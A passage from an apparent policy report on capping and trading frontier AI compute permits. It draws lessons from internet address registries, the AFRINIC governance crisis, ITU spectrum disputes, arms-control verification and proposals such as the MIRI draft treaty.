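If the permits cost $100 million per 10^26, the careful developer pays $80 million and the careless one $150 million. The $70 million difference is half the cost of renting the chips for this run, which would be about $140 million at $2 an hour. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to improve their safeguards, and nearly as strong a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Banks faced a similar temptation before 2008, when regulators also used risk weights and let them hold very little capital against mortgage securities that rating agencies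 had judged almost safe.

The multiplier also makes the cap less firm. If every developer earns a multiplier of 0.8, each permit covers 1.25 FLOP, and the example cap of 10 million H100-equivalents in effect becomes 12.5 million. If every developer had a multiplier of 1.5, it would become 6.7 million. Total training worldwide would depend on how generously evaluators graded, and if grades generally became more generous, the number of chips would rise without any vote by governments.

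Christoph could answer that 12.5 million chips held by careful developers are no more dangerous than 10 million held by average ones. That would be true if the multiplier measured risk accurately, but nobody knows whether good safeguards make a training run 20% or 90% less dangerous. A developer's record is also based on its earlier models, and its next one may behave differently.

Governments could keep the incentive without loosening the cap by adding a second limit on physical compute, or by rescaling the multipliers so that they always averaged one. With rescaling, though, each developer that improved its safeguards would raise the number of permits everyone else needed, which would give developers a reason to dispute each other's grades.

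### The same total in fewer hands

Compute permits differ from carbon permits because concentration matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter who buys carbon permits. Suppose instead that 100 developers each have compute permits for 10,000 chips, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If one company buys all the permits, it can do a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. The total number of chips hasn't changed, but the largest model could be trained with 100 times as much compute.

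The address market has the opposite problem, since trade there tends to split large blocks into small ones, which burdens everyone's routers. Registries can limit this by refusing to transfer fewer than 256 addresses. A compute authority would instead need a maximum, either on each run or on what one owner may hold. Without one, trade would make a cap on frontier compute much less useful for safety.

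Trade would also bring unused quota into use. The developer with a quota of 1 million H100-equivalents and work for only 600,000 would sell the right to use the other 400,000, and total training would rise just as it would under a use-or-lose rule. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks the cap is already too high. An authority could cancel part of the quota sold, so that the buyer received, say, 320,000 and the other 80,000 lapsed for that year. Sellers would still have a reason to give up quota they don't need, though a large deduction would discourage sales.

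### Few buyers

A market needs enough buyers and sellers to set a fair price, and few companies can afford frontier training. When Switzerland auctioned four licences for third-generation mobile networks in December 2000, several bidders merged or withdrew until only four were left, and each got a licence at about the minimum price. The auction raised around €20 per inhabitant, compared with about €650 in Britain earlier that year.

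A compute auction with four or five serious bidders could end the same way, with the public selling valuable permits cheaply. A rich company could also buy permits to keep them from a rival. At $1,000 per H100-equivalent, a tenth of the example cap would cost $1 billion a year, a small sum for a company that spends more than $100 billion a year on data centres. The purchase would make sense if it delayed a competitor by a few months. Limiting how many permits each owner can hold would prevent this more reliably than investigating the buyer's motives.

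Selling on credit would add another risk. In 1996 the American wireless company NextWave won mobile licences with bids of about $4.7 billion, payable in instalments, but it filed for bankruptcy two years later. The FCC tried to take the licences back, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it could not cancel them over missed payments. Much of the spectrum lay unused for years. An authority that sold compute permits should probably take payment in advance and issue them for only a year at a time. Otherwise a bankruptcy court might treat them as ordinary assets and sell them to the highest bidder, even if the authority considered that bidder unsafe.

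### Sales between rival states

Under the mixed formula, which reserves 2 million H100-equivalents for the regions, China would get about 0.93 million. If other countries sold their reserved shares freely, China could buy the rest of the reserve and roughly triple its quota. The United States would have a strong reason to outbid China or press its friends not to sell. Small countries might earn more from this rivalry than from any AI project, but their quotas would become bargaining chips in the same rivalry the cap was supposed to reduce.

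Governments have traded limits before under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that let countries sell spare emission rights. Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses because their industries had collapsed after 1990, the treaty's baseline year. When Japan bought rights from Ukraine, it could emit more without anyone else making a new cut. Countries that could never have filled their compute quotas would be in the same position as Ukraine, and their sales would let buyers run more chips without other countries running fewer.

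Arms control is a more cautious model. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. A country could raise its own limit if another member of its group lowered its limit by the same amount, which preserved the balance between the two sides. A compute agreement could likewise let American and European developers trade with one another but not with Chinese ones. That would be much easier for Washington to accept, but it would force neutral countries such as India and Brazil to choose a side before they could sell any of their shares.

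### Whether trade should stop at regional borders

Suppose the African body holds its reserve of 400,000 H100-equivalents and nobody outside Africa may buy from it. With few local buyers, the permits would be worth almost nothing there, while developers elsewhere would pay a great deal for them. American companies would have a strong incentive to set up subsidiaries in Nairobi to buy them cheaply, and the restriction would mostly benefit whoever was best at getting round it.

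If anyone could buy permits from the reserve, it would probably be gone within a few years. Filling it with chips would cost about $12 billion at $30,000 each, the price Bornstein and Bedi give for an H100, and complete data centres would cost about $32 billion at the Horinger campus's price. Renting out the permits at $1,000 each would bring in $400 million a year without any investment, which governments short of money would find hard to refuse. A permanent sale would be especially risky, because the seller might not know what the permits would be worth later. Nortel's creditors received $7.5 million for addresses that could have sold for more than $33 million eleven years later.

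Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, see a similar danger in giving every citizen a share of capital. They argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these shares, or the policy would no longer reduce inequality. A compute reserve for poorer countries has the same weakness, since it spreads access only as long as those countries keep their shares.

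Yearly leases would be a reasonable compromise. The regional body would offer its permits to local applicants first, then lease the rest to outsiders for 12 months. Africa would earn money from permits it could not use yet and would still have them when its universities and companies were ready to use them. Yearly leases would also make it easier to lower the cap as algorithms improved, since a developer that had bought a permanent share would resist cuts and probably demand compensation.

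### What a ban on sales would lead to

The best argument for allowing trade is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Holders of internet addresses sold and leased them outside the registries' rules, which left errors in the records. Holders of compute quotas would have even more ways to disguise a sale. A start-up could hand its finished model to a larger company, or the larger company could buy the start-up. A total ban would also stop cautious developers from earning money on quota they leave unused.

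The market in internet addresses is weak evidence that open trade in compute would be safe. It worked reasonably well because the registries did not mind who held the addresses, as long as the records were accurate. A compute authority would care a great deal who held compute, so it would have to approve each buyer for safety as well as identity, and check that the buyer's total stayed within the limit per owner. Those checks would slow the market and keep some willing buyers out, which seems acceptable for a cap whose purpose is safety.

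The same checks would have to cover takeovers, which the registries exempt from their needs tests. Otherwise, large companies that could not buy a small rival's permits would soon buy the rival to get its quota. The simplest remedy would be for a grant from the newcomers' reserve to lapse when its holder was taken over.

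## Checking holdings and enforcing the limits

Rules on holding and selling compute quotas need an accurate record of who has what, and a penalty for those who exceed their share. The internet registries and the ITU keep detailed records but can hardly punish anyone. Their systems work anyway because most users gain from following the rules. AI developers under a cap would not gain from following them, so a compute authority would need stronger means of detection and punishment than either regime has.

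### What an entry in each register proves

An internet registry's database shows which organisation the registry recognises as the holder of an address block. Staff check the organisation's identity when they grant or transfer addresses, so the name is usually right then, but it may be wrong years later if the holder has sold the block privately or gone out of business. Fraudsters have sometimes taken over the records of defunct companies by posing as their successors.

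If a member lies in an application or stops paying its fees, its contract lets the registry close the account, cancel the registration and later give the addresses to someone else. But routers do not check the registry's database before passing on traffic, so a former holder can keep using a block as long as other networks accept its announcements. The holder can also sue, as one company did when AFRINIC tried to reclaim several million addresses.

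Governments have tried to use the registries' records to punish people for conduct unrelated to the registries' rules. In 2011 the Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registrations of several address blocks that criminals were using. RIPE NCC complied at first, then went to court over whether the police had the power to give the order. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. RIPE NCC refused, to stay neutral. It does obey EU sanctions by freezing the registrations of listed companies, which stops the companies from selling their addresses but lets them stay online. Governments would press a compute register much harder, because cancelling a country's quota would be an attractive way to punish it for a war or a trade dispute.

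A satellite's entry in the ITU's Master Register is backed by a treaty, but it does not prove that the satellite is still there. If reliable information suggests that an entry is no longer in use, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau can question the government responsible for it. If the government does not answer, the Bureau can ask the ITU's twelve-member Radio Regulations Board to cancel the entry.

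| | Internet registry | ITU Master Register | Compute register (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry shows | Whom the registry recognises as holder | That a government notified a use and the Bureau recorded it | That someone declared certain chips at a certain site |
| It does not show | Who is using the addresses | Whether the station operates as recorded | What the chips are doing, or which chips nobody declared |
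| Legal basis | Contract | Treaty | None yet |
| Response to a breach | Cancel the registration | Publish findings, appeal to the government, cancel unused entries | Governments would have to agree on one |

### Route certificates

In February 2008 Pakistan's government told the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and the announcement leaked to the rest of the world. Routers follow the announcement that covers the smallest block, so for about two hours much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan, until other networks corrected their routes. The registries' records were correct throughout, but routers had no way to check announcements against them.

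The registries have since built that connection, called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). Suppose the provider in Fiji wants to protect its 1,024 addresses. APNIC issues a digital certificate confirming that the provider holds the block. The provider then signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest piece the network may announce separately. Operators around the world download these statements and compare them with the announcements their routers receive. If an announcement matches a statement, the route is valid. If it contradicts one, the route is invalid, and many large networks drop it. If no statement covers the block, the route is unknown, and networks accept it.

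Since 2024, statements have covered more than half of the IPv4 routes on the internet. They catch mistakes like Pakistan Telecom's very well. They are weaker against a deliberate attacker, because they only check which network an announcement claims to come from, and an attacker can forge that.

RPKI also strengthens the registry, but only to a limited extent. If APNIC revoked the Fijian provider's certificate, the provider's routes would be classed as unknown, and other networks would still accept them. The routes would become invalid only if APNIC gave the block to someone else and the new holder signed a statement of its own. APNIC and LACNIC publish statements that nobody may announce the addresses still in their pools, but APNIC advises operators to treat these as warnings and not to filter routes automatically. Operators in Europe dropped a similar proposal, partly because some engineers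 did not want the registry to police routing.

Designers of a compute register could make chips stop working by default. Under the licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, a chip would need a fresh authorisation from time to time to keep running. The register would then control the chips directly, without waiting for thousands of operators to act on its records. But a clerical error could shut down the computers of a hospital that had followed the rules, and whoever issued the authorisations could switch off much of the world's AI.

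### Interference disputes at the ITU

A government whose services suffer interference first writes to the government responsible for the transmitter. If that fails, it can ask the Bureau for help, and the Board can then publish findings and ask the other government to stop the interference. The ITU does not inspect stations and cannot order a country to switch one off, as New Space Economy's *Spectrum Scarcity and the Satellite Broadband Land Grab* points out.

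Iran's complaint about SpaceX's Starlink service shows how little this can achieve. Starlink's terminals need a licence in each country where they transmit, and Iran has not granted one. People smuggled terminals in anyway to get round state censorship. In October 2023 the Board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink at the ITU, to disable the terminals in Iran immediately, according to de Selding in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*.

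Starlink terminals kept working in Iran. The dispute returned to the Board's agenda in June 2024 (ITU (2024) minutes) and again in July 2025, when the United States and Norway both sent submissions (ITU (2025) minutes). An undated ITU page lists the Board's concerns at one stage of the dispute: Iran had no equipment that could locate every terminal, Norway had not replied, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Space Intel Report describes a cycle in which the Board repeatedly asks governments for clarification over many months. Western governments also had little desire to enforce a rule that would help Iran censor the internet. Iran eventually made using Starlink a crime, and it reportedly jammed the signals during the protests of January 2026.

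SpaceX can act much faster than the ITU. In October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. It also had the means to enforce the rule in Iran.

Deliberate jamming has been just as hard to stop. From 2009 someone in Iran jammed the satellites that carried the BBC's Persian television channel. France complained on behalf of the satellite operator Eutelsat, and in March 2010 the Board urged Iran to end the interference, but jamming from Iran continued in later years. In 2024 France, Sweden, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Ukraine complained about interference that operators had traced to Russian-held territory. In one case, children watching a Dutch channel saw Russian war propaganda instead of cartoons. The Board called the interference unacceptable and asked Russia to stop it and investigate. Russia replied that it had found nothing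 wrong, and the complaints continued. In January 2025 a Space Intel Report headline cited both the Starlink and Russian cases as showing the limits of the ITU's power.

ITU findings carry some political weight even when nobody acts on them, and Russia still sees some use in the ITU. In October 2026, Boris Vasilyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, called for ITU decisions against the use of Starlink to interfere in other countries' affairs, according to *ITU Decisions Needed Amid Interference Via Starlink in Internal Affairs* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

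The Board is much firmer about its own register. In July 2026 it refused the satellite operator Globalstar more time to launch a constellation, rejecting an argument that an earthquake had damaged the factory building the satellites (Forrester (2026), in *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time*). The ITU can enforce a deadline by changing an entry it controls, but to stop interference it needs a government to act against its own operator or army. The ITU's constitution also leaves members free to run their military radio installations, and governments would very likely demand a similar exemption for military data centres.

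### Why most users comply

Despite these disputes, nearly all networks use only their own addresses, and nearly all satellites keep to their frequencies, because breaking the rules usually disrupts the rule-breaker's own service. If a network announces someone else's addresses, for example, it receives only part of the traffic, its customers lose connections, and other operators soon block it.

The exceptions fit this explanation because they involve users who gain from breaking the rules. A jammer wants the two signals to interfere with each other. Some hijackers need addresses for only a few hours, like the thieves who diverted traffic from Amazon's network in April 2018 and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. The registers do little to stop these users.

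A developer would also gain from a secret training run. In a simple model, the developer gains g if the run goes undetected. If inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p, the developer loses that gain and incurs a penalty L. The expected net gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL, which is negative when p is greater than g/(g + L). If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 30, the developer should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10/40, or 25%.

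The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| Gain 10, penalty 30 | 25% |
| Cheating also costs the user 8, as when two networks use the same addresses | 5% |
| A cheat who gets caught pays the penalty but keeps the gain | 33% |
| Governments punish only half of the cheats they catch, and the rest keep the gain | 50% |
| Gain 100, penalty 30 | 77% |

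If breaking the rule hurts the user at least as much as it helps, nobody has to detect violations. Most disputes over addresses and frequencies are close to this case. The bottom row may be closer to frontier AI, where a government might believe that a lead in AI would decide a war. If a developer also kept its model after getting caught, no detection rate could deter it, because even a guaranteed penalty of 30 is smaller than a gain of 100. An enforcer would therefore have to stop a training run before it finished or prevent the developer from using the model.

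Short violations are harder to catch than long ones. If inspectors visit every quarter and have a 10% chance of noticing a violation each time, they will catch a year-long violation about 34% of the time, but they would probably get only one chance to catch a 90-day run. A developer with four times as many chips could finish the same run in about 23 days and might avoid inspectors altogether. Inspectors would also be likely to accuse innocent holders. If they checked 100 clusters four times a year and wrongly reported a violation in 1% of checks, they would make about four false accusations a year, some of them against holders in rival countries.

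The model also leaves out a government's fear that its rival is already cheating. A government that believes this will expect the agreement to collapse anyway, so the agreement's penalties will worry it much less.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping known sites from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding undeclared old chips. Seven of the eight proposals they compared include inspectors at data centres and seven include a register of where chips are, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip sales. They think the first two jobs are feasible. In the worst case, an authority could cut the power to a site it could not check, or halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

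Hidden chips are harder to check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If those chips performed like H100s, they would equal a tenth of the example cap.

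Epoch AI bases these estimates on company earnings statements, analysts' research and press reports, and it does not apply strict legal criteria to ownership. A register built from chip makers' own shipping records should be more accurate, provided the makers share them.

Satellite images help to find large data centres, which need distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software that examines such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s and their cooling, but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open-source information is enough to find most sites above 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them, but not to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study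 and that intelligence agencies may do better.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need most of a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it would not threaten a cap meant only to restrain the largest developers. But it would exceed the training limit in the MIRI draft treaty in about three days. Better algorithms make the problem worse each year because they let developers train an equally capable model on a smaller cluster, which satellites are less likely to find.

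Chip smuggling shows how poorly governments track chips now. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls in force since 2022. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the estimated total. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China and alleged that they had shown inspectors thousands of non-working replicas.

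An international register would have one advantage over export controls, since China would be a member with its own inspectors instead of the country the controls are meant to keep chips from. Smuggling is therefore better evidence about enforcement by one country than about a joint system. It does show that buyers' paperwork is unreliable and that inspectors need to test machines as well as count them. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach known servers. This could help inspectors track chips between visits, but only if the chips' owners run it honestly.

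### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could not tell from even a perfect count of chips whether a data centre was serving customers or training a forbidden model. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They interviewed 18 experts and identified six verification methods, which they call layers because each could work without the others if fully developed.

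| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Rivals must trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
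| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | They depend on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information with their own methods | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A developer could declare a training run and give inspectors a sealed record of its code, data and intermediate results. The inspectors would then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the run on a small cluster that both sides have examined. If the results match, the run was probably the one declared. The developer could still be running something else on other chips, so the inspectors would also compare the site's power use with its declared work. If the developer reports that 20,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s are idle, the site should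 draw about 12 megawatts less than at full load, and a much smaller drop would need an explanation.

Inspectors would also have to protect the developer's secrets, since a company will not show its model to a rival country's officials. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the inspectors' equipment and limit the information it can send out. They warn that verification could itself concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a tool that can disable chips.

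Governments could start on whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some commercial chips already have related security features because companies want to protect their data in the cloud, but those features were not designed to convince a foreign government. Scher and colleagues think that mechanisms secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, plus further time to make new chips or refit old ones.

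### Compute disclosures by companies

Inspectors also need to know who is using a chip, because the user is often not the owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A register of owners would therefore almost completely miss these two leading developers.

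In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project proposed that developers regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development needs such reports, even one that does not mention compute. For example, a company that promises to delay using a new model internally could break the promise on chips the auditors cannot see. Auditors would have to confirm that the visible chips did what the company reported and that the company had no other chips. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the arguments.

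Larsen and Dean set out the procedure a week later. For every job on its chips, the company logs the chip-hours, user and chip type, and for most jobs also the model or data involved. It converts the hours to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which jobs made its models more capable. It also estimates how much compute stood idle. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. An auditor then checks the report.

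Larsen and Dean would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California already requires of large developers, and later move them to a channel with heavier legal liability, such as financial statements. They worry most about compute that a company uses outside its own systems and about capabilities research filed under another heading, because either could happen without anyone intending to lie.

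They do not consider the basic procedure robust enough for companies under strong pressure to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That error might be tolerable in a scheme meant to slow all developers slightly, but it would be too large for a strict ban.

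Auditors can also check the reports more easily when they have a legal system behind them. An American auditor can compare a developer's logs with its cloud bills, and a court can punish an executive who lied. A Chinese official reading the same report would have to trust the auditor, and an American reading a Chinese company's report would have to trust that company's auditor.

### Inspectors and sanctions in the MIRI draft

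The MIRI draft is written for governments that do not trust one another. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every government would have to register each cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, including its location and serial numbers where available, and move those chips into declared sites. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

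Inspectors would continuously monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and could require chips to stay off if they could not tell what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

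A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, which the accused government would have to give within five days. The suspicious government could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site on 24 hours' notice. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But each one would need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

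The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, probably because an accusation does political damage to the accuser, who would also be embarrassed if the inspection found nothing.

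If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a government with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act alone, using cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

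Iran has no nuclear weapons, though. The threat of a strike might deter a small country, but the United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war. In the model's terms, the penalty would be very large but unlikely to be imposed. More likely, the other side would punish cheating by leaving the agreement and racing again. That would hurt the cheater only if the other side noticed in time, so the draft gives both governments all the information the inspectors collect and also lets them run their own intelligence checks.

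### Making chip supply conditional

A supplier can punish a country by refusing to sell to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts regulation. Each country would oversee its own developers, and an international agency would check that the oversight met common standards. Under a further treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. The scheme would start with a unique number for each chip and a register, then add random audits and later security features in the chips.

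Belfield notes that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A few exporters could therefore enforce the treaty by withholding exports, which is much less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

The penalty would also grow with time. If the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling every nine months, a country that lost its supply of new chips would see its share fall by three quarters in 18 months. But a developer planning a 90-day run would have finished long before then. The country's existing chips would keep working, so it could follow the rules while it built up a stock, then break them. Licences that expire unless the supplier renews them would prevent this, but they depend on the security features that nobody has yet made strong enough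 to resist a determined state.

Conditional supply also works only on countries that import chips, so governments could not use it against the United States, the main supplier, or for long against China if it made its own chips. Governments elsewhere might see certification as American export control under another name. Belfield adds that his proposals would be much less effective if developers no longer needed large concentrations of chips, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread over many small sites.

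### Parts that exist and parts that do not

| Task | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording holdings | Chip makers' sales records, public estimates of ownership | A shared register of chips, owners and tenants |
| Finding large sites | Satellite images, electricity data, intelligence agencies | Reliable ways to find well-hidden sites |
| Checking workloads | Developers' own records, some security features in chips | Taps, sensors and chips that rival governments trust |
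| Inspecting | Nuclear and chemical inspectorates to copy | Inspectors with authority over data centres |
| Punishing | National export controls and sanctions | A credible penalty for the United States or China |

Regional bodies could check who rents chips at local data centres and audit companies that receive grants from a regional reserve. An African body would probably know better than an inspector from Vienna whether a start-up in Nairobi is genuine, but it would need other regions' records to trace chips the start-up rents abroad.

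Regional bodies are poorly suited to inspecting the largest clusters. China would not believe the reports of a North American inspectorate, and the United States would not believe those of an Asian body whose largest member was China. Each government would want its own inspectors at the other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union had at each other's missile bases after 1988.

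## What happened when Africa's address registry broke down

A regional compute body would be a small organisation in charge of something that large companies elsewhere badly want. AFRINIC, the internet registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, has been in that position for more than a decade. In 2019 it discovered that someone had taken millions of addresses from its records. It then lost its board, and in 2023 a court appointed a receiver to run it. A petition to dissolve it is still before the Supreme Court of Mauritius, where it is incorporated.

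### Why Africa still had free addresses

AFRINIC opened in 2005, when Africa had few internet providers, so the region used few addresses under the needs test. In 2011 IANA split its last blocks equally among the five registries, which gave AFRINIC as many addresses as registries with many times its demand. By 2015 the other four registries had run out or were giving out only small rations. AFRINIC did not begin its tightest limits on new grants until 13 January 2020, according to BTW Media, and still had 6.9 million unused addresses in September 2021.

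An African provider paid little more than a membership fee for addresses that sold elsewhere for about $26 each in 2019 and $50 to $60 in early 2022. At those prices, the 6.9 million addresses were worth between $180 million and $410 million.

Few people in the region seem to have thought of addresses as worth money. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on interviews with nine experts. One said that AFRINIC's members had not seen addresses as valuable assets. Another remembered engineers saying, about ten years ago, that Africa would not need IPv6 because so much IPv4 was unused. A third said that keeping addresses inside the region was meant to keep prices low for African networks. That policy helped local providers, but it also created the gap between African prices and those elsewhere that made African addresses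 worth taking.

### Addresses missing from the pool

In March 2019 AFRINIC received a court order, requested by the FBI, about suspicious activity in several of its address blocks. Its board asked APNIC to help investigate. That December the American journalist Brian Krebs reported that companies founded by AFRINIC's policy coordinator appeared to have sold tens of thousands of African addresses (Krebs on Security, 2019). The coordinator, the second person AFRINIC hired, had resigned in October. Ron Guilmette, the researcher who traced the blocks, estimated that all the stolen addresses he had found were worth more than $50 million.

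AFRINIC (2021) audited its database against old logs, support tickets and the applications that should have existed for each grant. It found that 2,371,584 addresses had left the free pool without any justification, and that the records of another 1,799,168 legacy addresses, which were granted before AFRINIC existed, appeared compromised. A former hostmaster, one of the employees who maintained the records, had moved addresses to his own company, which then sold them. Some of the stolen blocks carried a false legacy label.

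By December 2020 AFRINIC had taken back about 1.06 million of the addresses missing from the pool. The other 1.31 million were registered to two organisations that AFRINIC was still investigating. Some of the companies that lost blocks sued in June 2020 and dropped the case three years later.

### Four blocks for Cloud Innovation

The largest dispute concerned addresses that AFRINIC itself had granted. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* reports that between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC gave four blocks totaling 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. The blocks make up more than a third of a /8, and at recent wholesale rents of $5 to $6 per address, they could bring in more than $30 million a year.

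Cloud Innovation leased addresses to other networks, many of them outside Africa. AFRINIC alleged that this broke the company's registration agreement. Emmanuel Vitus, a consultant and critic of the company, cites October 2026 measurements by the data firm IPinfo in *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* (2026). IPinfo detected 461,393 AFRINIC addresses outside the region, and 375,808 of them were in Cloud Innovation's blocks. But that is only 6% of the company's holding, so the measurements are little evidence of where most of its addresses are. Vitus also accepts that they do not settle whether the company broke its contract, since an address detected in one country may serve customers in another.

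Cloud Innovation went to court in March 2021 to stop AFRINIC from acting against it, and won an interim order. In July the court ruled for AFRINIC, which then moved to end the company's membership. Cloud Innovation appealed, and AFRINIC agreed to follow the interim order until the appeal ended. The appeal failed, but by then the company had obtained another injunction, and it has kept its addresses.

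### Frozen accounts and a board without enough members

On 23 July 2021 a judge let Cloud Innovation freeze AFRINIC's money at two Mauritian banks, up to $50 million according to Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023). The court voided the order after 84 days. In September the company tried to seize all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, and the court refused within four days. Cloud Innovation also claimed $1.8 billion in compensation and another $80 million for defamation. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 87 cases between June 2020 and October 2025, and Cloud Innovation brought more than half of them.

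Litigation also blocked board elections. As directors' terms expired, too few remained to make decisions, leaving AFRINIC without a working board from 2022. Its chief executive's contract also expired, with no successor arranged.

In March 2023 Cloud Innovation, which AFRINIC had accused of breaking its rules, asked the court to appoint a receiver. In September the court appointed one to run AFRINIC, with instructions to preserve the organisation and hold elections. The court had ordinary company-law reasons. A later judgment kept the receiver in place because AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director and needed an election, according to a summary by Wilberforce Chambers, a set of London barristers. AFRINIC's appeal held up the receiver's work until 15 October 2024, when the court restored the order and allowed two months for the vote, according to the NRO. The two months passed without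 an election, and in February 2025 Gowtamsingh Dabee took over as receiver.

### The annulled election

AFRINIC's resource members hold addresses and vote for the board, while its registered members have the rights that company law gives to members, which can include power over the company. In April 2025 ICANN and others discovered that the Mauritian company register listed Cloud Innovation as a registered member, the only address holder with that status. AFRINIC (2025), then under the receiver, blamed the registrar and said it had corrected the entry in June.

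ICANN also objected that the committee choosing candidates, which was chaired by an English barrister, had no member from Africa. The receiver answered that outsiders would be more neutral because every region's seat was up for election. On 18 June ICANN asked the Supreme Court to order a new committee. The judge ruled the next day that ICANN had no legal standing to make the request, and that restarting the process would only leave the registry without a board for longer. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) describes an interim injunction that the Tanzanian internet providers' association had obtained a few days earlier over the voting rights of newer members.

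In-person voting took place on 23 June. Each member could carry at most five proxies, but the organisers accepted any number of powers of attorney, documents that let one person act for another. At least one of these documents was unauthorised. *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), an account by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, reports that the committee's chair suspended the election that afternoon. Two days later the receiver said that counting had continued, then annulled the election the same evening.

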